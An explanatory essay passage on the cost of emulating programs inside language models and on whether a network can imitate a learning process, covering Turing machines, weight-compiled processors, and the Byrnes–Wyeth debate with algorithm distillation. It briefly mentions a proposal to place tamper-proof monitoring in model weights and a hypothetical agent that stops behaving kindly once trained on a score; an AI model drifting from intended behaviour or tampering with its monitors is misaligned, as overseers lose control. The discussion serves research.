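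Some teachers have no readable steps. A network that chooses a chess move in one pass leaves only long lists of internal values, and a skilled toolmaker cannot state how much force each strike needs. The student must then learn from results alone, and how well it can do so depends on whether an approximately right policy gets approximately right results. In chess it often does, so even a network without search can play well. Fortnow similarly observes that P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks work well on the problems people care about. The hardness results show that no method can learn every short, fast program from its outputs if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but they leave open how many useful skills resemble parity. Nobody has a general way to tell in advance which ones do.

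## What does it cost to run a capable program inside another system?

No practical learner can reconstruct a program that uses a secret key from its outputs alone, but anyone who has the code and the key can run the program and get every output right. Emulation therefore avoids the need to learn the program. The time and computation it requires depend on how many steps the emulating system needs for each step of the program, how fast it takes them and how often it makes mistakes.

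### Universal machines

Turing's claim that one computer can stand in for all others rests on a proof from 1936. The machines in that proof have a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Because the table is finite, someone can write it as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing's *universal machine* reads this description and reproduces each step of the original machine by finding the matching rule, changing the symbol and recording the new state and head position.

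Finding a rule takes longer in a longer table, but the time doesn't grow as the calculation proceeds. Memory is a bigger problem when the emulated machine has several tapes, each with its own head. A universal machine with fewer tapes has to store their contents together and move between head positions that may be far apart. With a single tape, emulating t steps can take about t² steps. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a machine with two tapes needs only about t log t steps.

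One method of emulating a Turing machine keeps the emulated heads in one place and shifts the contents of the tapes past them. The contents on either side of the heads lie in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cells, each with some empty space. Most steps move symbols only between the smallest blocks. The machine rearranges a block of 1,024 cells about once every 1,024 emulated steps. Each rearrangement takes about 1,024 steps, so the block adds roughly one step for each step emulated. Every other block size adds about the same, and a calculation of t steps involves about log₂ t sizes, so emulating it takes roughly t log₂ t steps.

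For ten billion steps, log₂ t is about 33, so the overhead is about 33 times a constant that depends on the emulated machine. For a trillion steps, it is only about 40 times that constant. In most cases, whether an emulation is practical therefore depends on how fast and reliable the emulating system is.

### Turing's game on paper

In 1948 Turing and the economist David Champernowne began to write a chess program, before any computer could run it. The program considered each of its own moves and each reply, followed captures until the position was quiet, and then compared the two sides' material. In 1952 Turing played it against a colleague, Alick Glennie, by working out its moves on paper. Each move took him about half an hour. Glennie won in 29 moves, so Turing spent about 14 hours running the program by hand.

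Half an hour is surprisingly short, because thirty moves with thirty replies to each give 900 positions to evaluate even before counting captures, which leaves two seconds for each. Turing probably took shortcuts. When programmers at ChessBase, a chess software company, later rebuilt the program, some of its moves differed from those in the recorded game. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, suggested that Turing had dismissed moves that looked bad without calculating their values.

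### Ten billion instructions

Modern engines do far more work for each move. Suppose an engine examines ten million positions and needs 1,000 processor instructions for each, or 10¹⁰ instructions in total. The time for one move then depends on who or what carries them out:

| System | Assumed speed | Time for one move |
|---|---|---|
| One core of an ordinary processor | 3 billion instructions a second | 3 seconds |
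| Language model, one token per instruction | 100 tokens a second | 3 years |
| Person who never stops | 1 instruction a second | 317 years |

The calculation also has to be almost free of errors. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of completing N steps without a slip is (1 − e)^N, which is close to exp(−eN) when e is small. For an even chance,

e = (ln 2)/N = 0.69/10¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹

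or one slip in 14 billion steps. Some slips would do little harm, since a wrong value for one position in ten million rarely changes the engine's move. But a slip in a memory address or in the record of which instruction comes next can ruin everything that follows.

Two experiments from 2026 provide measurements for the language model. In *Qwenputer*, Agrawal (2026) built a simple processor out of weights and placed it inside a small language model, which writes a few tokens for each instruction. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) report that similar machinery ran at 85 to 90 tokens a second on one graphics processor. At three tokens per instruction and 87 tokens a second, the engine's move would take about 11 years.

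Agrawal's processor ran 18 million instructions without an error. If errors occurred at random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in six million, and that limit is some 2,400 times higher than the chess calculation can tolerate. But the processor's weights perform exact arithmetic, so any errors would come from flaws in the design and would recur whenever the same case came up. The processor also passed the official test programs for its type, which is therefore better evidence that it works correctly than the length of the run.

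Ordinary language models, which learned to follow instructions from text, are much less reliable. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between three pegs. The models failed at about the same number of discs even when the question included the solution method. Critics pointed out that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, which explains some of the failures.

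Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested execution more directly, with a task that required no planning. Models received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total of the numbers as the words came up. Many models that began without errors became less accurate as they continued, partly because mistakes in their own earlier text made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

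Repetition can make an unreliable executor much more reliable. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. They asked a small model for one move at a time in separate requests, showed it only what it needed for that move, and repeated the request until one answer led by three votes. The model's error rate was about 0.2%. Even if all its wrong answers agreed, the chance of a wrong answer winning by three votes is only about 0.002³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹.

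A lead of four votes would reduce the error rate per step to 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives about an 85% chance of completing ten billion steps without an error. But it would take at least 40 billion requests, and voting does not help if the model tends to make the same mistake each time.

### What one forward pass can do

A language model could save a lot of time if it did the whole calculation in one forward pass. Most language models are *transformers*, networks whose layers run one after another. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* brings in information from selected earlier tokens, and other units then calculate with it. A layer can do many calculations at once, but each has to start from the results of the layers before it. A network with 40 layers therefore does 40 rounds of calculation in a pass, however hard the problem is.

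Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, each containing the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 17 and follow the numbers for 1,024 hops. A 40-layer network that makes one hop per layer completes only 40 hops. But the network can instead use its first layer to work out where two hops lead from every box. The second layer can combine these results to find where four hops lead, and the tenth reaches 1,024. A fixed number of layers can thus replace a much larger number of steps if the problem allows such shortcuts. Complexity theorists believe many problems do not, but they have not proved it.

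Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, describes the limit in terms of circuits. A standard forward pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, each of which can count how many of its inputs are on. The class even includes the division of very long numbers. But a program that loops until some condition holds may need any number of rounds, so no fixed number of layers is enough for all its inputs.

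Chain of thought removes this limit by spreading the calculation over many passes. A model with 40 layers can carry out up to 40,000 rounds in sequence over 1,000 tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that transformers without chain of thought can solve only what shallow circuits can solve. If the number of tokens can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way.

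### Tokens per emulated step

The theorems about P do not establish how much slower the transformer is than the program. Three constructions from 2025 and 2026 achieve progressively smaller slowdowns. Let t be the number of steps the emulated Turing machine takes and s the number of tape cells it uses.

In June 2025 Li and Wang emulated a Turing machine by using a network's context window as a queue. Each token in the window holds one cell of the tape, and the tokens also record the machine's state. To write the next token, the network reads the oldest one, which then drops out of the window. Moving the head one cell to the right takes a single token, but moving it one cell to the left requires copying the whole tape until that cell comes round again. An emulated step can therefore take about s tokens, where s is the number of cells on the tape.

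Li and Wang's second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (December 2025), splits the tape among many queues of increasing size. As in Hennie and Stearns's method, the large ones hold distant cells and seldom need rearranging. They prove that this takes about s^(6k/K) tokens per step, where s is the number of tape cells, k is the number of tapes, and K is the number of layers multiplied by the number of attention units in each. With two tapes and K = 6,000, which is within the range of today's large models, the exponent is 0.002. For a million cells, s^0.002 is about 1.03, so the number of tokens per step is nearly constant. Two tapes are enough because Hennie and Stearns showed that they can simulate any number of tapes with only a logarithmic slowdown.

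In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) have each token record one step of a Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. This keeps the number of tokens per step constant, but the record of a long run may not fit in the context window. The network can therefore stop from time to time, write a summary of the tape and continue from the summary alone.

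| Construction | Tokens per step | Window size | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang, June 2025 | proportional to s | proportional to s | fixed size |
| Li and Wang, December 2025 | s^(6k/K) | s + 1 | fixed size, but a lower overhead needs a larger K |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, May 2026 | constant | proportional to t, or to s with summaries | depth and width grow with log t, or log s with summaries |

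At 100 tokens a second, and ignoring constant factors, ten billion steps on a tape of a million cells would take about three million years with the June construction and about three years with the one from May 2026. These are steps of a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach a distant cell. An ordinary processor can fetch any item in memory directly, so a chess engine would need many more Turing machine steps than processor instructions.

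The window has to hold the program's memory, but it does not need to hold the whole history of the calculation. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that any calculation of t steps on a machine with several tapes can be rearranged to use only about √(t log t) cells. For ten billion steps, that is about 580,000 cells, ignoring constant factors, but the rearranged calculation takes vastly longer.

All three constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Li and Wang note that a fixed transformer could in principle solve any search problem by running Levin search, which tries all programs side by side. But the search would be as impractically slow as it is on any other machine.

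Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a search program that solves Sudoku puzzles by trying digits and backtracking. Networks that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while networks of the same size without summaries failed once the record of the search became too long. Making them larger helped, as the theory suggests, but increasing the precision of their numbers from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. The researchers caution that theory still overestimates what training can achieve, since transformers are hard to train even on simple state machines.

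### Processors made of weights

Engineers can calculate a model's weights directly instead of training it. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues chose a transformer's weights so that it worked as a small computer when its output was fed back in as input. Its only instruction subtracted one number from another and jumped to a different place in the program if the result was not positive. This instruction is enough to write any program, though the program is often very long.

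*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended the idea to 22 kinds of instruction in a network with eight layers and 4.7 million weights. The first layer fetches an instruction, the next two fetch the numbers it needs, the fourth subtracts and the fifth stores the result. The sixth and seventh choose the next instruction, and the eighth corrects small rounding errors. Each forward pass carries out one instruction. The weights stay the same for every program because the program is part of the input. Adding an instruction that writes to a calculated address shortened a Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284, so the choice of instructions has a large effect on the number of passes.

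A language model normally takes longer to produce each token as its text grows, because attention compares the newest token with every earlier one. Over a million tokens, this comes to about 500 billion comparisons. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer built by the company Percepta that avoids most of these comparisons. It interprets WebAssembly, a compact code that programmers can translate C and other languages into, and according to Tzamos it executes millions of steps in seconds.

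austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, explains the trick, which is to turn each memory lookup into a problem in plane geometry. Suppose the network stores address i as the point (2i, −i²) and looks for address j with the pair (j, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives

score = 2ij − i² = j² − (i − j)²

which is highest when i = j. For j = 5, address 5 scores 25 and its neighbours score 24. The network can find the highest-scoring point by repeatedly halving the set of candidates, so a lookup among a million entries takes about 20 comparisons.

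At 100,000 to a million steps a second, ten billion steps would take 3 to 28 hours, far less than the 3 years in the first estimate. This is because the transformer is tiny, with seven layers and a width of 36 numbers per token, according to Turkcan. It is a dedicated machine rather than a general language model. The record of its calculation would grow to billions of tokens.

Agrawal instead put the processor inside a working language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Many of this model's layers keep a table of numbers that normally fades a little with each token as new information blends with the old. A compiler set the weights of 11 extra layers so that nothing fades and each write replaces exactly one row, which makes the table usable as computer memory. The model's original weights did not change. To use the processor, the model writes an ordinary tool request, and the extra layers write the reply.

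On three sets of arithmetic problems with long numbers, the results were close to those of the same model with an external Python tool:

| Problem set | Model alone | With internal processor | With Python tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Multiplication | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Mixed multiplication and division | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

*Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that each set had only 40 questions, so the differences between the last two columns amount to one question each. The summary adds that a separate driver program has to load the processor's basic software and hide its working from the original layers. *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, by divagr1925, lists 9 billion weights for the published version, more than twice as many as the original model has. In a similar project, *nesformer*, dbreunig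 compiled the processor of the NES games console into another Qwen3.5 model.

A processor of this kind can run a neural network as one of its programs. Chawla and Dhiman describe an extended version, QwenPU, that ran a story-writing model with only 260,000 weights. The large model had to write about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story, or 25,000 for each character. At 87 tokens a second, one character would take almost five minutes. The small model needs about 520,000 arithmetic operations per token, so QwenPU performed about ten operations for every token the large model wrote. At the same rate, emulating a model with a billion weights would take nearly four weeks per token.

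Chawla and Dhiman avoided nearly all of this by compiling a story-writing network directly into the large model's layers, so that a single pass produces one character. To keep the arithmetic exact, they had to train a network whose hidden units are either on or off. It has 5.7 million nonzero weights, over twenty times as many as the other story model, but predicts text less well, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894. A program that suits the host system can therefore run thousands of times faster, but it may do its task less well.

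Short calculations can also fit into a single pass. Sah compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication with numbers of up to six digits into two language models. The models got 99.17% and 100% of the problems right, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% when Sah instead trained the same models on 12,800 examples. The circuits only work for the lengths they were built for.

### A network written in one reply

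In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model can write a network's weights directly, as a compiler does. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write small networks that play video games, without training them or trying them out. For a simplified version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, it wrote a network with 20,486 weights that scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

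Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. The new networks averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore working from the game's rules rather than reproducing a network it had seen.

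The comparison with the trained network is less impressive than it looks. Goworek and colleagues think the MIT researchers tuned their training poorly, because another study had reached 679 on the same game with the same learning method, though its scoring may have been different. When they asked for Python programs instead of weights, every model's programs scored higher than its networks, and Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as its programs.

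Astra's Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights. Six units track the ball's direction and predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate the weights back into Python, and both translations matched the network's move in all 49,189 situations tested. Astra had apparently thought of a short program and written it as a network.

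Other replications support this. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude wrote networks for five simple control tasks and games, each time putting a formula into a few units and leaving the other weights at zero. The best attempts matched or beat a fully trained network on three of the five. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), which used unpublished games, written networks handled new levels better than networks of the same design trained on a few levels, because the rules contain information missing from those levels. But a single standard reinforcement learning update destroyed most of a written network's success, so it was a poor starting point for further learning.

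The method depends on having a program to write down. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a short set of exact rules. Astra's three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same design reaches 97%. Astra could describe digits as strokes and loops, but the descriptions were too crude to replace thousands of training examples.

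The MIT post also reported that Astra improved a small language model's mathematics by changing 0.016% of its weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that this experiment also used Python programs, so it is a different achievement from writing a network in one reply. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, similarly distinguishes the post's results measured over thousands of trials from those that rest on three or four correct answers.

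### Calling the program as a tool

A language model connected to a chess engine can call the engine instead of emulating it. The model writes the position and a request in about 50 tokens, waits three seconds while the engine runs ten billion instructions, and reads the move. At 100 tokens a second, the exchange takes under four seconds, about 26 million times faster than emulating the engine at one token per instruction. The engine's processor also makes errors too rarely to matter here. The model still has to recognise when the engine would help and copy the position correctly, but emulation requires both too.

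Building a program into the weights makes sense mainly when a separate program is unavailable or undesirable. Chawla and Dhiman mention applications that cannot rely on a remote service, but acknowledge that a separate program can also run on the same device. Sah's circuits let a model calculate in the middle of a sentence without handing control to outside software. Turkcan suggests building fixed safety rules into networks that interpret camera images, and Agrawal proposes putting monitoring tools in a language model's weights, where the model could not tamper with them. These programs are short, so a large overhead may be tolerable. That overhead is not tolerable for a strong chess engine, and a developer who has the engine and permission to run it would do better to connect it as a tool.

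## Can a system copy the way a program learns?

A network trained on Stockfish's moves imitates how Stockfish played when the moves were recorded, and it does not improve with use. AI researchers disagree about whether a network trained on the record of a program getting better could also imitate how the program learns, and so keep improving as the program would.

### A test with AlphaZero

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, turned the question into a test during a discussion with Cole Wyeth, another researcher:

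1. Train AlphaZero at chess by self-play until its rating reaches 2500, then stop.
2. Train an ordinary network, such as a transformer, on the record of AlphaZero's rise, using any or all of the versions saved along the way.
3. Freeze the network's weights and let it play no training games.
4. Ask it to continue the improvement and play at 3500, as AlphaZero might have done after millions more games.

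Byrnes was confident that the network would fail. In his view, copying AlphaZero as it stands at one moment is easy, but the record doesn't give the network a way to get from 2500 to 3500.

Wyeth at first agreed that the network would fail. When Byrnes explained that the question also covered future imitation learners, Wyeth replied that one could succeed if it had the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games. It would not have to use AlphaZero's own search and training procedure. These conditions change the test a great deal, because the student would need about as much experience as its teacher did. Copying would therefore save few or no games, though it might spare someone the work of designing a learning procedure.

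The writer Gwern Branwen objected to a different point, Byrnes's doubt that a general-purpose network could take over AlphaZero's tree search. Gwern described how a language model could write the search out as text. A Go board has 361 points, so a position with a value estimate for each point takes about 722 tokens. A model that considers 14 moves and 14 replies to each has to write 211 positions, including the first, or about 152,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token context window. The model then uses what it found to correct its estimates for the first position, trains on the corrected version, and moves on to another position.

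Gwern acknowledged that the scheme would probably be much less efficient than AlphaZero. At 100 tokens a second, one position would take 25 minutes and a 200-move game would take three and a half days. Byrnes had no particular objection to the scheme, because he saw it as another example of a system that learns by updating its weights, in this case by training on its own corrections.

| Proposal | New games after the record ends | Do the weights change while it runs? |
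|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's test | None | No |
| Wyeth's future learner | About as many as AlphaZero played | Possibly |
| Gwern's written search | As many as it likes | Yes |

In a later exchange, Wyeth said more specifically that the student should carry out something like weight updates while it runs, either by changing its weights in a way it has learned or by using internal values rich enough to do the same job. Text in the context window would probably not be enough. So neither reply defends the frozen network in Byrnes's original test.

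The dispute began with Wyeth's plan for making AI safe, which relied on the idea that a system trained only to imitate people would probably be safe. Byrnes argued that such a system would be too limited to be useful unless it could also keep learning, and that further learning might change its behaviour. His example was a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it then improves by reinforcement learning on the score. Wyeth answered that the plan was to imitate people faithfully for longer, including the way they learn, without adding a separate goal such as a score.

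### Why Byrnes thinks copying stops at the snapshot

Byrnes set out the argument in full in an essay of March 2026. His example is a *deep Q network*, a kind of program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It predicts how many points each action will eventually bring. After each step it compares the prediction with the points it received plus its prediction for the next situation, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. Suppose a transformer watches such a program learn the game Breakout over a million steps, from random play onwards, and trains to predict each move. The argument then runs as follows:

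1. Once training ends, the transformer's weights are frozen. Only the contents of its context window and the internal values it calculates from them can change.
2. It may well play as the deep Q network played at some stage of the record.
3. The deep Q network improved because each update changed its weights, and later updates built on earlier ones. To continue the improvement, the transformer would have to work out what millions of further updates would do to a different network.
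4. Solomonoff induction could do this, because it considers every program, including the deep Q network's learning procedure. Training a transformer only finds the transformer that fits the record best, and that may be nothing like the procedure.
5. The only practical way to know the result of millions of updates is therefore to perform them. A system that does so is running the learning procedure itself, which Byrnes no longer counts as imitation learning.

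Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because its training text contains plenty of writing by people with that knowledge. But it cannot imitate Joe's learning in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field nobody has written about. Byrnes doubts that models can imitate years of learning, but he allows that future ones might match what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, since people learn little in that time and a forward pass can imitate a few weight updates.

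The last step of the argument is an unproven judgement about what is practical. Some learning has shortcuts. A program can fit a straight line to data through thousands of small updates, but a formula from basic statistics gives the same line at once. A student that discovered such a formula could get the result without performing the updates. Nobody knows such a formula for chess, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because the games AlphaZero learns from depend on all its earlier updates.

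Part of the disagreement is about what the term "imitation learning" covers. Wyeth responded that a student could learn by imitation to run the teacher's learning procedure, and that this would still be imitation learning. Byrnes accepted a version of this in principle. If engineers wrote down a family of learning procedures that included the teacher's, a student could use the teacher's behaviour to find the right one. But the search would be difficult. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches for learning procedures have covered only about 100 bits of choices, far fewer than it takes to write such a procedure from scratch. Each candidate has to learn for a while before anyone can see how it learns. A family with just 20 bits of choices has about a million members, so trying them all would take about a million training runs. Fewer runs might be enough if partly correct procedures gave partly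 correct results that could guide the search.

### Notes in the context window

A frozen language model can still write notes and read them later. Alex, a commenter on the essay, argued that a model could keep learning this way. When it works out a new idea over many layers, it can write an explanation, and the early layers of the next forward pass can start from that explanation.

Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks. Ideas in linear algebra build on each other, so a reader cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. At every token, the model has to make sense of the books again within a single forward pass, and any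 notes it writes are more text that it has to make sense of in the same way. A person with the same books would take weeks or months to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she studied, and her notes would gradually come to make sense to her.

The previous section showed that written steps remove the limit on sequential calculation, so a language model could in principle emulate any learning program in text. Byrnes concedes this but considers it unrealistic, because the model would be following instructions without understanding what they produced. He and Alex mostly disagree about whether a model can write explanations good enough for its own early layers to use. Alex agrees that current models are bad at this but thinks reinforcement learning could teach it. Nobody has tried the experiment with linear algebra.

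A developer can also train the notes into the model's weights. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a method in which a model attempts a task and keeps a record of what happened. The teacher is the model with this record in its context window, and the student is the same model without it. Training brings the student's behaviour closer to the teacher's, so that it acts as though it remembered the experience. Byrnes would count this kind of self-distillation as real continual learning because the weights change, though he doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to develop new concepts.

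### Memory that updates itself

Another reader pointed out that the limit in Byrnes's argument comes from the fixed number of layers in a transformer, regardless of how its weights were trained. A recurrent network has no such limit, because it carries a memory from each step to the next and revises it every time. If the memory held a billion numbers, it could in principle represent the billion weights of another program, and each revision could represent one update to them.

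This objection is right about where the limit comes from, and Byrnes agrees that such a network could exist. But he expects that training would never find it in practice, and that it would run many orders of magnitude more slowly than the program it copied. He also thinks that no training method can teach a frozen network to keep learning in this open-ended way, so switching from imitation to reinforcement learning would not help.

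A recurrent network can certainly copy a simple learning rule. One rule, *upper confidence bound* or UCB, chooses between slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. In a common version, it gives each machine the score

score = average payout so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on that machine. It then plays the machine with the highest score. After 100 plays, a machine with an average of 0.6 over 50 plays scores about 1.03. One with an average of 0.4 over only five plays scores about 1.76, so the rule tries that one next. A reader of Byrnes's essay trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB over 50 plays and reported that it went on learning successfully up to the hundredth. But UCB needs only a count and a total for each machine, whereas AlphaZero's learning changes millions of weights that all affect one another.

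### Algorithm distillation

Researchers had tried to copy learning itself years before this exchange. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers on the complete histories of reinforcement learning programs. Their method has three stages:

1. Run the teacher separately on many related tasks, from its first random attempts until it has found the best policy. Save every observation, action and reward in order.
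2. Train a transformer to predict each of the teacher's actions from the history before it.
3. Freeze the transformer, give it a new task with an empty context window, and let the window fill with its own attempts.

This is behaviour cloning with the usual −log P penalty, except that the window covers several attempts at the task, or *episodes*. The teacher acts better in later episodes, so a student has to anticipate that improvement to predict the teacher's actions well.

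In the simplest navigation task, Dark Room, the student moves around a 9 by 9 grid and gets a reward only at an invisible goal. Each episode lasts 20 steps and starts from the centre, and the goal doesn't move between episodes. Dark Key-to-Door has an invisible key and door, which gives 6,561 (81²) possible tasks. The researchers collected 2,000 learning histories for each of these environments, and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze that the student saw as images.

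In all of them, the frozen student improved from episode to episode on new tasks. A transformer trained in the same way on expert play alone mostly did not improve, because its training data did not show a teacher exploring. Near-best results required a window of two to four episodes. In Dark Key-to-Door, students trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no improvement on new tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 showed some, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

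Byrnes's test has a problem because it uses a single task, chess. A student could learn from the record how AlphaZero played at each stage without having to find a general rule for improving. A fairer version might use the records of AlphaZero learning many board games.

### What did the students learn?

The students improved in fewer episodes than their teachers, and Laskin and colleagues concluded that the students had learned a more efficient learning algorithm. Sam Marks, an AI researcher, soon offered a simpler explanation. Because the goal doesn't move between episodes, a student can do well by exploring until it finds a reward and then returning to the same place.

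In Dark Room, this takes very little learning. A student can use 20 moves to walk four squares from the centre to the edge and then sweep the 16 squares of the neighbouring quarter. Four such episodes cover the whole room. After that, the student only has to remember where it found the reward.

Byrnes makes the same criticism with a video game. Suppose a player spends most of 20 tries looking for an opponent's weak point before beating it, and a friend who was watching then beats it in two tries with the same strategy. The friend has learned how to beat that opponent, but not necessarily how to find weak points. Learning faster than the teacher is therefore weak evidence that a student has copied the teacher's way of learning. The teachers also reached slightly higher final scores than the students.

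One test, with ten slot machines, is harder to explain this way. The rewards were usually on the odd-numbered machines in training and on the even-numbered ones in the final test. A student that had only learned where the rewards usually were in training would have done badly. The distilled student did almost as well as its teacher, UCB, so it must have relied on the results of its own plays. This is real learning, but of a simple kind that needs only counts and totals.

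Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a perfect student would do under this training:

P(action | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(teacher's action | history, task)

where the sum covers all the training tasks. The student works out which task it probably faces and then acts as the teacher would at that point. Suppose there are two tasks, and the history makes the first three times as likely as the second. If the teacher would go left with a probability of 0.9 in the first task and 0.2 in the second, the student goes left with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73.

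The formula applies only to histories that the teacher could have produced. In Byrnes's test, every recorded history ends at 2500. A student could predict the whole record perfectly and then either level off or keep improving, depending on the rule it happened to learn, because nothing in the training distinguishes the two. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats choosing the learning histories as the critical decision in designing such a student.

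### Longer histories

Four episodes of Dark Key-to-Door contain 200 steps. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contain about 3.5 billion, at 80 moves per game counting both sides. A transformer's computation grows with the square of the length of its context window, so researchers have looked for ways to remember a long history that need less of it.

Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network whose work grows only in proportion to the length. They tested it on four simulated robots, with networks of 6 to 14 million weights, and shortened the histories by keeping only some of the episodes:

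| Task | Training tasks | Teacher's steps per task | Episodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaches an unknown point | 70 | 100,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Arm pushes an object to an unknown place | 35 | 500,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Two-legged runner matches an unknown speed | 15 | 400,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Four-legged robot runs in an unknown direction | 30 | 500,000 | 1 in 10 |

Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, though only slightly on two. It came close to the teacher's final level only on the reaching task. Longer windows generally helped on the harder tasks, and the runner learned effectively only when the window held the entire shortened history. On the pushing task, students with short windows did well almost from the first attempt. This suggests they had learned a policy that suits most versions of the task, as Byrnes's criticism predicts.

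Ma and colleagues kept the transformer and added a second one that compresses older history into a fixed-size memory. They tested the student on slot machines, with 50 plays before and 50 plays after a stretch of random actions without rewards. This interruption lasted 50 steps in training. When it lasted 100 or 200 steps in the test, the student with compressed memory still matched UCB, while a transformer with a long window did much worse. So a student can learn to use its earlier experience after a longer gap than any it saw in training.

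In Dark Key-to-Door, the new method beat ordinary algorithm distillation, but two methods that had received extra information, such as the best actions, scored higher. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their teacher, which was far from the best possible policy. If the students had learned a general way to improve, they might have overcome a weak teacher. The result doesn't settle whether they learned one, because the teacher's method may have been unable to do any better, and a faithful copy would have stopped at the same level.

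### Copying the update rule

All these students see only what the teacher did. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, also showed the student the numbers inside the teacher. One of their teachers was SARSA, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. It describes each combination of situation and action by a list of numbers, φ, and multiplies them by a list of weights, w, to get the estimate. After n steps it updates the weights:

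new w = w + (α/n) × Σ [r + γ × (next estimate) − (current estimate)] × φ

Here r is the reward, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. If the current estimate is 0.5, the reward is 0.2, the next estimate is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the expression in square brackets is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. The current estimate is too low, so the update raises it.

The student was a single-layer transformer. It received the current w and 20 steps of experience, and had to output the new w. Liang and Lai proved that suitable weights exist, and that training reaches them if it starts close enough. They then trained the transformer on 5,000 randomly generated tasks, each with nine situations and four actions. The weights it learned matched the ones in the proof almost exactly.

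On 100 new tasks, the researchers repeatedly fed the student's output back in as the next w, used it to choose actions and collected more experience. The student's results stayed close to SARSA's from nearly random play to a nearly optimal policy. The student also matched SARSA on a different kind of task, finding the shortest safe path around a cliff. These results are much better evidence for imitation of learning than the earlier ones, because the student had copied the rule itself, which doesn't depend on the task or the stage of learning.

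The student learned by imitation to run another program's learning procedure, as Wyeth suggested, but the updates still have to happen one at a time, as Byrnes would expect. The transformer's own weights stay frozen while w, a second set of weights, changes after every pass, so a million updates take a million passes.

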